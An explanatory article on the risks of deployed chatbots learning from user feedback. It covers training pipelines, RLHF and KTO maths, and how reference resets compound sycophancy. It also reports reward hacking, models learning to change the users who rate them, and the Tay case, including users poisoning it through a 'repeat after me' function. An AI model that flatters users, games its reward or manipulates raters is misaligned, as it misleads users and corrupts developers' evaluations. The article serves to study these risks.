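# Risks of letting deployed chatbots keep learning from live user interactions

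## How a chatbot learns from its users after release

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its output depends on its weights, billions of numbers that developers set in training. Training usually has two stages. During pre-training, developers adjust the weights until the model predicts the next token well across an enormous collection of text. During post-training, they adjust the weights again, using example answers and ratings of the model's own answers, so that the model responds to questions instead of continuing them. In the simplest arrangement, the weights stay fixed once the company releases the model, however many conversations people have with it.

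Learning after release means changing a deployed model, or what it stores, with data from its own users. Several large companies use what people type, rate and correct to change the model or the notes that a chatbot keeps about each person. A chatbot that takes up a correction within one conversation is not learning in this sense, because the earlier messages are just part of the text that the model receives, and a new conversation starts without them.

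Researchers worry about three kinds of harm. Users can deliberately teach a model abuse or falsehoods, a danger many people associate with Microsoft's 2016 chatbot Tay. A model can enter a feedback loop, in which its outputs shape its next training data, and learn to win users' approval in ways that harm them. Its behaviour can also drift, changing gradually and unintentionally over successive updates until the results of pre-release tests no longer apply to the model in use.

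### From one conversation to a new version

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot to review her budget for a café. The chatbot points out two weaknesses but misreads her profit margin as 4%. She answers, "No, the margin is 14%." The chatbot apologises and writes a much more positive review, and she presses thumbs-up and leaves.

The company already has the text of a user's conversation, because the chatbot needed it to reply. Whether the company may keep that text for training depends on the user's settings and on whether the user rated a reply, such as with a thumbs-up, since submitting a rating often shares the whole conversation.

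The next step is labelling. The thumbs-up is already a label, but it is ambiguous because she may have liked the corrected number or the praise. Her "No" is also useful, but a person or another model has to work out which reply it refers to and what was wrong with it. Human reviewers judge whether replies in a subset of Gemini chats were low-quality, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026).

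The company then filters the data. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that the company takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training sets. In *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, describes automated tools that remove or obscure sensitive data. These measures protect privacy, but they are not designed to keep the chatbot from learning bad lessons. A privacy filter would leave the café conversation and its ambiguous thumbs-up in the training data.

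The fullest public account of the remaining steps is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which the company wrote after withdrawing a ChatGPT update that flattered users. OpenAI starts with a pre-trained model, trains it on ideal responses, and then runs reinforcement learning, in which the model responds to prompts, a set of reward signals scores the responses, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers often test many small adjustments separately before combining them. The result is a checkpoint, a saved version of the weights that the company can test, release or restore.

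Before releasing a new model, OpenAI runs it through standard test sets and safety evaluations, and has experienced staff talk to it. The company then gives the model to a small share of users in an A/B test, which compares it with the current version on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. User approval can therefore be used twice, first to train the model and then to judge whether the training worked, and a model that has learned to please people may do well both times. If OpenAI is satisfied, the new model replaces the current one for all users. OpenAI released five major updates to its GPT-4o model in ChatGPT in roughly the year to May 2025.

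### Two ways to train on ratings

People rate far fewer responses than a chatbot writes during training. Developers can train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how people would rate a response, and use its prediction as the score in reinforcement learning. This lets them score responses that no user has seen, but the score is only an estimate of users' ratings, which are only a rough guide to quality. The chatbot can therefore learn to score well without doing what the score was meant to measure, a failure called reward hacking. To limit this, developers commonly penalise the chatbot for moving too far from a reference model, usually the version from before this round of training.

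The other route, preference training, uses the ratings directly, without a separate reward model. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced one such method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), in 2023. Each training example consists of a prompt, a response that someone preferred and one that they rejected. Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference model.

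A thumbs-up button does not produce such pairs. Most users see one response and rate it, or don't. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, works with single responses that carry a good or bad label. Its name comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who studied how people judge gains and losses from a reference point. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

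$$L_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\right],$$

$$v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(r(x,y)-z_0)\big) & \text{if the label on } y \text{ is good}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(z_0-r(x,y))\big) & \text{if the label on } y \text{ is bad,}\end{cases}$$

$$r(x,y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x), \qquad z_0=\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)\big).$$

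Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is a response to it, $D$ is the set of labelled examples and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over them. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability of the response under the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is its probability under the reference model, so $r$ is positive when training has made the response more likely. The baseline $z_0$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $r$ over responses $y'$ generated by the current model. It measures how far the model has moved overall. In practice, developers estimate $z_0$ from other examples in the batch. The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how quickly the curve flattens. $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ are the weights on good (desirable) and bad (undesirable) examples, and $\lambda_y$ is whichever applies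 to $y$.

At the start of training, the model and the reference model are identical, so $r$ and $z_0$ are both zero and each example contributes half its weight to the loss. Training reduces the loss by making well-rated responses more likely than the baseline and badly rated ones less likely. The two weights let a developer compensate when thumbs-up far outnumber thumbs-down. But no term in the formula depends on whether a rating was deserved. If the café owner pressed thumbs-up because of the praise, training makes the entire response more likely, including both the praise and the corrected arithmetic.

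### Signal, storage and speed

People who say chatbots "learn from their users" often conflate three things: which signal the developer uses, what that signal changes, and how quickly and for whom the change takes effect.

A chatbot can learn from explicit feedback, which is a deliberate rating or correction such as a thumbs-down or "that is wrong". It can also learn from implicit feedback, which the developer infers from behaviour such as rephrasing a question, keeping an edit or leaving. A third option is to train the chatbot to imitate the user's own text. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a report on a public chatbot from Meta, notes that imitation suits conversations in which both sides play similar parts, and that it brought large improvements in LIGHT, an earlier deployed system. Imitation suits an assistant badly, because people give an assistant orders and don't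 want it to learn to give orders back.

The signal can change the model's weights, an adapter or stored memory. An adapter is a small set of added weights that alters a model's behaviour while the base model stays fixed, so a company could in principle keep a separate one for each user or session. Stored memory doesn't change any weights. Instead, the system saves text and later adds some of it to the model's input. For example, when a user writes, "Yes, it's all true, my cat is black!", BlenderBot 3's memory module might save "I have a black cat." for use in later replies. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), a comparison of eight updating methods, similarly distinguishes between methods that change a model's context, its parameters (weights) or its memory.

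Whether a chatbot stores what it learns in memory or in its weights affects how easily a mistake can be undone. Google tells Gemini users that they can stop a past chat from shaping personalised replies by deleting it. Anthropic promises not to use a deleted conversation in future training, but deletion does not remove what the conversation has already contributed to a model's weights. Memory also has risks. OpenAI reported cases in which stored memories worsened sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear at the expense of truth or their interests), though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

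An online update happens during or right after an interaction, before anyone reviews it. A batch update trains on a collected set of interactions and reaches all users later as a new version. "Continual learning" can mean either. The title of the BlenderBot 3 paper has an asterisk on the word "continually". According to the footnote, training would happen in successive large batches and "the model is not updated online." However, the chatbot could add an entry to its memory in the middle of a chat, which changed it immediately for the person talking to it.

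### Training an agent from its user's replies

Some research systems update a model's weights while it is in use. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents one built for OpenClaw, an agent that carries out tasks on a person's own computer. The user's machine sends each exchange to a server that hosts the model. The user's next message serves as evidence about the previous reply, and a separate judge model extracts up to two signals from that message.

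The evaluative signal is a score from the judge model, which reads the reply and the user's reaction several times and votes +1, −1 or 0 each time. The majority vote becomes the reward. A reply should get +1 if the user answers "Thanks, looks good" and −1 if the user asks the same question again, even though the user hasn't rated anything.

The directive signal exists only when the user's reaction also indicates what to change. If the user writes "you should have checked the file first", the judge model condenses this into a short hint. The system then runs the original reply through the same chatbot model with and without the hint in the prompt, and compares the probabilities of likely tokens at each position. Training moves the probabilities produced without the hint towards those produced with it. One sentence of correction can therefore affect every token position in the reply, whereas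 a score gives one number for the whole reply. A vague hint can push the two sets of probabilities far apart and destabilise training. Wang and colleagues therefore generate several candidate hints, choose the one that leaves the most overlap in likely tokens, and cap how much any single token can contribute.

Wang and colleagues tested the system on users simulated by another language model: a student who wanted homework answers that did not look AI-written, a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading, and a teacher who wanted warm comments. A training step followed every 16 samples. The researchers counted the sessions until the agent's first reply met a user's preference three times in a row. When the three users shared one model, this took an average of 10.3 sessions, compared with 14.5 for Mem0, a system that stores memories without changing the model's weights. When each user had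 a separate model, it took 15.0 sessions, compared with 15.1 for Mem0. Changing the weights therefore had a clear advantage only when each user's conversations also changed the model the others were using.

Grading met the assistant's standard if it was at least 100 tokens long, and comments met the teacher's standard if they contained phrases such as "well done!" An agent could therefore pass without grading anything correctly. The experiment shows that a handful of conversations can change a small model's habits, but it does not show whether users end up better off. The student, for example, wanted to disguise AI-written homework, and a model that learns to do this may not benefit the student.

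These systems differ on all three counts:

| System | Signal | What changes | When, and for whom | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 3, training | Chats and users' feedback | Weights | Batch; everyone | Shuster and colleagues |
| BlenderBot 3, memory | The user's text | Stored memory | Online; the person chatting | Shuster and colleagues |
| ChatGPT, April 2025 update | Thumbs ratings, among other signals | Weights | Batch; everyone | OpenAI |
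| Gemini's Memory feature | The text of past chats | Stored information | As the person uses it; one user | Google |
| OpenClaw-RL | Replies, corrections, repeated questions | Weights | Online; one user, or several sharing a model | Wang and colleagues |

### Why developers want it

The oldest argument for learning from users is that paid raters work from instructions, so their data reflects what the researchers thought to ask for. Shuster and colleagues point out that this data is unlikely to match the changing wishes of people who use a chatbot for their own reasons, and that collecting it takes a lot of money and effort. They argue for putting BlenderBot 3 on a public website and learning from anyone who uses it. They also concede that real users may not care enough to give useful feedback, and that some will be hostile.

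The second attraction is low cost, because users supply conversations and ratings as a by-product of using the service. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Tahaei, 2026), a study conducted with the online marketplace eBay, describes feedback after release as potentially cheap, scalable and representative. It also found that companies' existing feedback tools were hard to discover, used unclear terms and were designed with little attention to what the user gains. If only a few users find these tools, their ratings may not represent the rest.

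A model's facts stop at its training cutoff, while officeholders, prices and laws keep changing. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* tested ways to update a small model, Qwen3-8B, using facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026. Of the methods compared, reinforcement learning adapted best to changed facts, but it was sensitive to noise in the reward. That sensitivity is a problem for learning from public ratings, which are much noisier than the known correct answers used to set rewards in this test. The new facts also came from Wikipedia rather than from users, so the result supports updating models in general but gives little reason to think that chats are a good source of facts. A chatbot can also look up information without changing its weights, as BlenderBot 3 did by searching the internet when a conversation required it.

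### What ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do by default

ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* (September 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all say they train models on users' conversations. Their default settings differ in detail.

OpenAI turns on data sharing by default for ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro users, who can switch it off, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on but disable model training?* Sharing is off by default for business and API customers. Google turns on Gemini's Keep Activity setting by default for users aged 18 or over, and may use their saved chats to train generative models while the setting is on. By default, Google does not train on audio recordings or on video from live conversations.

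Claude is harder to classify as opt-in or opt-out because Anthropic describes the user's choice in two ways. Under its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), the company may train on users' material "unless you opt out of training through your account settings". According to its *Is my data used for model training?*, it uses chats if "you choose to allow" it. Both descriptions have some basis. New users select a preference when they sign up, and Anthropic required existing users to select one after 8 October 2025 to continue using Claude. The consumer terms do not cover commercial services such as Claude for Work.

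OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may all use chats for training when a user gives feedback, even if that user has opted out. If a ChatGPT user who has opted out presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. Anthropic also reserves the right to train on rated material after an opt-out. If a Gemini user submits feedback with Keep Activity off, Google collects up to the last 24 hours of that person's chats as context and may use them to improve its machine-learning technologies.

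None of the three companies describes online updates to the weights that all its users share. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists "ongoing evaluation and improvement after deployment" as a stage of development without giving a schedule, but the company's 2025 account of ChatGPT clearly describes batch updates, with tests between training and release. Some narrower products, including the code editor Cursor, update faster. For the big chatbots, the public evidence points to batch updates but doesn't rule out faster ones, because data policies set out what a company may do with a conversation but rarely when. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, told ABC News that outsiders don't really know what companies do with chats once the chats enter training, or what data the companies remove first.

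## What the mathematics predicts about feedback loops

Users' reactions can reinforce behaviour a chatbot's designers did not want, even when every user is honest. Suppose users rate flattering answers slightly higher than plain ones. Training then makes flattery more common, users see and rate more of it, and the next version learns from those ratings. Whether the chatbot ends up slightly more flattering or very flattering depends largely on which earlier version serves as the reference model.

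### One round of training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to earn a high reward while staying close to a reference model. For each prompt $x$, the developer wants the policy $\pi$, meaning the model's probabilities for all possible responses $y$, that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[R(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\right).$$

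$R$ is the reward, usually a reward model's score, and $\beta$ is now the strength of the KL penalty. To find the best policy, define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{R(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for $R$ and substituting it into the objective turns the objective into

$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\right).$$

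The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the best choice is $\pi=\pi^*$. This result is standard, and *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) builds its training method on it.

Ideal training multiplies each response's old probability by $\exp(R/\beta)$ and rescales. A stronger penalty brings these multipliers closer together, so the model changes less.

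### Why small biases can compound

Now suppose the developer repeats this every round, with users who have the same tastes throughout. If the reference is always the original model $\pi_0$, every round has the same solution, and the bias enters only once. If the developer instead resets the reference to the latest version, each round multiplies the previous round's probabilities by $\exp(R/\beta)$ again. After $n$ rounds,

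$$\pi_n(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{n\,R(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

A single round with a penalty of only $\beta/n$ would produce the same result. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) states the same equivalence, assuming each round reaches its optimum.

Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of a chatbot's answers are flattering and that $\exp(R/\beta)$ is 1.2 times as large for flattering answers as for others. The odds of flattery start at 1 to 9, and each multiplication by $\exp(R/\beta)$ raises them by a fifth.

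| Rounds | Flattering answers, fixed reference | Flattering answers, reference reset each round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 11.8% | 11.8% |
| 6 | 11.8% | 24.9% |
| 12 | 11.8% | 49.8% |
| 13 | 11.8% | 54.3% |
| 24 | 11.8% | 89.8% |

Thirteen rounds take 65 hours with an update every five hours, and over a year with monthly updates. Each update looks harmless compared with the previous one, so a test that compares only consecutive versions could pass all thirteen.

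Developers have good reasons to reset the reference anyway. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a paper on training models to reason, reports that the penalty can dominate training until the model barely changes, and describes periodically replacing the reference with a recent snapshot so that the model keeps improving. Resetting compounds what the reward gets right as well as what it gets wrong, so it is dangerous only to the extent that the reward is wrong.

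Some feedback loops have no reference penalty. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, studied image generators that offer several pictures, let the user pick one, and later train on the picks. They proved that when users choose among very many options, $t$ rounds of retraining are equivalent to RLHF from the original model with $\beta=1/t$. The average reward rises, differences in reward between outputs disappear, and the model eventually produces only the highest-scoring outputs.

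In one experiment by Ferbach and colleagues, the reward was an image classifier's confidence in its own answer, which seems unrelated to the picture's subject. But over ten rounds the mix of subjects became increasingly uneven, because the classifier was more confident about some subjects than others. Mixing real pictures into each round kept the proportions roughly even. They also proved a limit on how far the model can move when every round includes samples from a fixed reference. With four options per choice, this limit is guaranteed only if users' picks make up less than a quarter of the training data.

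*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports four rounds of RLHF on a small language model, with a larger reward model standing in for human raters. Restarting from the original model each round was the most robust choice. When training continued from the latest version, the model learned to exploit errors in its reward model and did not recover in later rounds. But fresh ratings also made the reward models more accurate from round to round, so repetition is not always harmful. The simulated ratings were correct by definition, however, whereas human raters can share a bias that collecting more of their ratings would not correct.

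### From raters' preferences to sycophancy

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when such a bias makes a model more sycophantic. They consider prompts that reveal a false belief and divide the answers into those that agree with it and those that correct it. If the reference model agrees with probability $p$, one round of ideal training changes that probability by

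$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z},$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $\exp(R/\beta)$ over agreeing answers and $m_0$ is the average over correcting ones. Agreement increases exactly when $m_1$ is larger. With the numbers in the illustration, the change is $0.1\times0.9\times0.2/1.02$, or about 1.8 percentage points, which matches the rise from 10% to 11.8%.

The factor $p(1-p)$ protects a model that rarely agrees with a false claim. If it agrees only 0.1% of the time, one round makes almost no difference. Resetting the reference weakens this protection because the odds of agreement still grow by a fifth each round. Starting from 0.1%, the agreement rate would pass 50% after 38 rounds, or about eight days at one update every five hours.

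Under the usual model of how people compare two answers, the average reward gap between agreeing and correcting answers equals the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing one. This average can be negative even when raters usually prefer agreement. Suppose they choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 10% of the time in the tenth. The log-odds are about +0.2 for each of the nine and −2.2 for the tenth, so the average is slightly negative and weak training would reduce sycophancy. The effect of strong training is harder to predict, because a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can outweigh the average.

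Shapira and colleagues then tested publicly available reward models on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a reply. For each prompt they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts, so correction scored higher on most. The researchers also generated several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of candidates increased, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had the higher average reward and fell on the others, as the theory predicted. The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 is consistent with this mechanism, though a single case can't establish the cause.

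Shapira and colleagues conjecture that raters may favour agreement because they share the user's mistake, and that this should happen most when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer. This matters for learning after release because people who press thumbs-up in a chatbot are rating replies to their own prompts, whereas paid raters usually judge replies to other people's. Shapira and colleagues expect models to become more sycophantic when users rate replies to their own prompts, but they did not test this. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes another source of bias, the rater's state when judging.

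The same algebra suggests subtracting $\beta\log(m_1/m_0)$ from the reward of agreeing answers whenever that number is positive. This keeps agreement with false beliefs at its original rate while changing the rest of the training as little as possible. In the illustration, flattery would stay at 10%. But the developer needs a reliable way to detect agreement, and a model can learn to exploit the detector's errors too.

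### When repeated retraining settles down

The mathematics so far treats users' tastes as fixed, but in practice their reactions may change with the chatbot. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the general theory of models that change the data they learn from. In its example, a bank predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

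Let $\theta$ be a model's parameters and $D(\theta)$ the distribution of data that appears once the model is in use. $\ell(z;\theta)$ is the model's loss on a data point $z$. A model $\theta_{\text{PS}}$ is performatively stable if

$$\theta_{\text{PS}}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_{\text{PS}})}\left[\ell(z;\theta)\right].$$

This means that retraining the model on the data it produces returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a unique stable point if

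$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{L}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ limits how much the data can change for a given change in the parameters, and $L$ limits how abruptly the slope of the loss can change. The loss must also be strongly convex, which means it curves upwards by at least $\gamma$ everywhere and so has a single lowest point. Each round then multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most $\varepsilon L/\gamma$, which is less than 1.

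Without such conditions, repeated retraining may never settle on a stable model. In one of their examples, the outcome is 1 whenever the model predicts less than one half and 0 otherwise. Every retrained model is wrong as soon as it is deployed, and the predictions alternate between 1 and 0.

Language models may not meet these conditions. A neural network can usually produce the same outputs with many different settings of its weights, so its loss has no single lowest point. Users' reactions may also change abruptly, for example when many people notice a new behavior in the model at once and complain. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that the convergence guarantee no longer holds if any one of the three assumptions fails. The theorem then can't rule out drift, but the model won't necessarily drift.

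Later work relaxes the conditions. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) defines stability in terms of a network's predictions instead of its weights, which avoids the problem of duplicate settings. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) obtains stability without requiring strong convexity or weak influence on users. But according to *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), this kind of stability belongs to a random mixture of models and took many deployments to reach.

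The most optimistic result comes from Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*. In the simplest version, the average outcome is $a f^*+b f_t$, where $f_t$ is the current model's prediction and $f^*$ is a "stable signal" that doesn't depend on the model, such as the quality of a video. With a penalty of strength $\delta$ on large predictions, retraining gives

$$f_{t+1}=\frac{a f^*+b f_t}{1+\delta}.$$

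Retraining with a penalty converges whenever $|b|<1+\delta$, so a large enough penalty can control any amount of influence. The ranking implied by the stable signal survives. Hardt argues that if clicks depend 90% on where a platform displays an item and 10% on its quality, retraining eventually settles on ranking items by quality.

This is only partly reassuring for chatbots, because the stable signal is whatever part of people's reactions does not depend on the model, and that could be a constant liking for praise as easily as a constant liking for accuracy. The type of penalty also matters. Hardt's penalty measures distance from zero, a fixed point. If it instead measured distance from the latest version of the model, the multiplier on $f_t$ would become $(b+\delta)/(1+\delta)$, which is above 1 whenever $b$ is, so the penalty would slow a runaway loop but never stop it.

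A stable model isn't necessarily a good one. If users have come to expect flattery, a chatbot that flatters them could be stable, because retraining it on their ratings would produce the same chatbot.

### Incentives to change the users

A model can improve its score by giving better answers or by changing the people who judge them. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines the second possibility. A news recommender scored on predicting clicks does better if its readers become more predictable. This creates an incentive to change the readers, but the incentive may not affect the system's behavior, because ordinary training rewards only the current prediction and ignores how that prediction affects later readers. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive hidden, and warn that a seemingly harmless change to the training method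 can reveal it, so that the system begins to act on it.

The researchers tested this with a simple prediction task in which a deliberately bad guess now made later targets easier to predict. Models trained in the ordinary way did not exploit this. The researchers then added an outer loop that trained many models in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the models often learned to guess badly now to get easier targets later, even though the measure of performance had not changed.

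In a toy news recommender, the outer loop improved accuracy faster but also caused larger changes in readers' interests and in who kept using the service. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically narrowed to a single type of reader. Krueger and colleagues had built these effects into the simulation, so their experiment shows only that selection among models strengthened them. Moving models between separate copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence, largely solved the problem in the simple tasks but not in the recommender.

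A company that compares versions of a chatbot on ratings and usage, then keeps the winner, is also running an outer loop. It compares far fewer candidates than these experiments did, so the effect should be weaker. Later experiments with simulated users show that chatbots can learn manipulation more directly, from the reward.

Forbidding all influence would also rule out good arguments, because they change people's minds too. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight ways to define a system's objective when the system can change what people want. Each either permits some undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious to be practical.

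Research on recommender systems also shows that better predictions don't necessarily help. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019) models how a user's interests change in response to recommendations and when they become extreme. In the model, a perfectly accurate recommender often makes them extreme quickly, because it keeps offering what the user already likes. The best remedies in the model were to keep showing some items at random and adding new ones. The chatbot equivalent might be to keep showing and rating some answers that the current version would rarely give.

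### Who rates and who leaves

Users' ratings can mislead a developer even if nobody's tastes change. Suppose that 1,000 people receive flattering answers, and that 600 like them and 400 don't. If 5% of the satisfied people press thumbs-up and 1% of the dissatisfied people press thumbs-down, the developer receives 30 positive ratings and 4 negative ones. Approval appears to be 88% when it is 60%. This distortion arises whenever satisfied and dissatisfied people differ in how often they leave ratings. The weights in KTO can't correct it, because people who don't leave ratings contribute no examples.

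The problem grows when dissatisfied users leave. If a tenth of them leave each month and everyone else stays, about 113 of the 400 dissatisfied users remain after a year. True approval among the remaining users rises from 60% to 84%, although the chatbot is the same and nobody has changed their mind. Krueger and colleagues included this effect in their recommender, where readers became more or less loyal depending on how much the top article interested them.

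These selection effects also make a fixed reference less protective. A fixed reference stops the same bias from being counted again in every round, but it doesn't stop the bias from growing. If the people who dislike flattery leave, the next reward model will learn a larger preference for it, and the chatbot will move further from the original even though the penalty for doing so hasn't changed.

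### How large is the bias?

The mathematics can't determine the most important number, how strongly real feedback favours the wrong answers. The factor of 1.2 was invented, and the conclusions are very sensitive to it. With a factor of 1.02, flattery would need 111 rounds to reach half of all answers, which would take about 23 days with an update every five hours but more than nine years with one a month. With a factor of 0.95, users would on balance penalise flattery, and 13 rounds of resetting would cut it from 10% to 5.4%.

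*Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) extends the theory to language models that learn from data they helped to produce. It treats the data's sensitivity to the model as a quantity to estimate from observations. The tests by Shapira and colleagues don't provide that estimate for live chatbots, because they count how often a reward model favours agreement on prompts written to contain a mistake, not how much a product's own users favour it across ordinary conversations.

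## Case reports from Tay in 2016 to ChatGPT in 2025

The best-known evidence of how real users affect a chatbot comes from products that went wrong in public, but this evidence is hard to interpret. A chatbot may post something vile because users taught it to, because its original training data contained similar material, or because a user told it what to post. Only the first is learning after release, and the journalists who covered these scandals usually had no way to tell which had happened.

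### Tay

Microsoft released Tay, an entertainment chatbot for Americans aged 18 to 24, on the morning of 23 March 2016. Anyone could talk to it on Twitter or on the messaging services Kik and GroupMe. According to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft's Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019), Microsoft had trained it on anonymised public data and on material from professional comedians. The company planned for it to learn more language from the people it talked to.

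Tay began with banter and lame jokes. Within hours it was denying the Holocaust, praising Hitler and abusing feminists, including the game developer Zoë Quinn by name. Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours. *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016) reports that it posted about 93,000 tweets, while IEEE Spectrum gives more than 95,000, which is nearly 100 a minute in either case.

Much of the abuse was organised. A few hours after launch, someone on 4chan, a message board known for provocation, posted a link to Tay's account and urged readers to flood it with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic language. Neff and Nagy cite a reporter who found users of 4chan and a similar board, 8chan, sharing screenshots of their private conversations with Tay and explaining how to make it repeat offensive statements.

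### What Tay repeated and what it may have learned

If a user told Tay to "repeat after me", it posted whatever came next. CNN (2016) and Quartz's *Microsoft's AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk* both describe tweets that users produced this way. These tweets did not require learning, since a chatbot that never changed could have posted the same words.

CNN reported that other users tricked Tay into agreeing with hateful statements. Microsoft had advertised Tay's ability to comment on photographs by inviting people to send selfies, and some users exploited this feature to get remarks about Hitler. These responses were serious failures, but they are not evidence that earlier conversations had changed the chatbot, because the users supplied the offensive subject in these exchanges.

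The argument that Tay learned from its users rests on offensive replies that nobody had asked for. In an example from IEEE Spectrum, a user innocently asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay answered that Gervais had learned totalitarianism from Hitler, "the inventor of atheism". The article presents this as language Tay had absorbed from trolls. It may have been, but the reply also looks like a scrambled factual statement. Tay could have picked up the connection from its original training data, since arguments about Hitler and atheism are common on the public internet.

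*AI & Trust*, a university teaching case from Ethics Unwrapped, gives an example that fits learning better. A user tweeted to Tay that Jews had probably carried out the 9/11 attacks, but admitted not really knowing. Tay soon tweeted the accusation as fact. If Tay was answering a different person, this would be decent evidence that one user's claim had reached another user. But the teaching case doesn't identify whom Tay was answering, and the conspiracy theory was already old and widespread.

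Tay could plausibly have learned this quickly without any change to its weights. Microsoft built it on the technology behind XiaoIce, its Chinese chatbot. Neff and Nagy describe both as systems that store conversations, search them for situations like the current one and rank the possible replies. Such a system could pick up a slur by adding one user's message to a shared store and retrieving it when someone else wrote something similar. That would be an online update affecting every user. Neff and Nagy don't claim to know that this happened, however, and they say that explaining Tay's inner workings was not their goal.

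Microsoft never published the mechanism behind Tay's inappropriate responses, and its explanations shifted over two days. In its first statement, covered in Ingram's *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (2016), Microsoft blamed learning: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". In another, quoted by NPR (2016), it blamed a coordinated effort "to abuse Tay's commenting skills". Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research division, then apologized in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), writing that attackers had "exploited a vulnerability" and that the company had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". The later explanations fit abuse of a repeat function at least as well as they fit learning. Lee didn't identify the vulnerability, and Microsoft declined to give NPR details of how it had written Tay's algorithm.

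Later accounts often express more certainty than this evidence supports. PromptRiskDB's *Tay Poisoning* reproduces an entry from ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the US non-profit MITRE. According to the entry, users poisoned Tay through the repeat function because each forced repetition also became training data, which led Tay to produce similar language for innocent users later. Letting anyone write training examples by command would have been a remarkable design error. This is possible, but Microsoft's public statements do not confirm it.

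Quartz wrote at the time that it was unclear how much Tay had "learned" from hateful users, and nobody has published the logs that could settle the question. With them, researchers could check whether the worst unprompted replies matched earlier messages from other people, and whether such replies became more common as the attack went on. Tay is therefore strong evidence that hostile users will organise against a public chatbot within hours, but much weaker evidence about what learning added to the damage.

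### Whether Microsoft could have prevented it

Lee wrote that before releasing Tay, Microsoft had built "a lot of filtering", run studies with diverse groups of users and stress-tested the chatbot under various conditions. Yet NPR pointed out that developers usually stop chatbots from repeating words such as "Hitler" and "genocide", and that Tay apparently had no such safeguard.

CNN noted that Microsoft had described Tay's original data as cleaned and filtered, but that the company did not seem to do the same with what Tay learned later. If so, Microsoft checked the data it chose but not what users wrote. An ordinary chatbot learns only from data its developers choose, so a team used to building those could easily overlook the need to check what users write.

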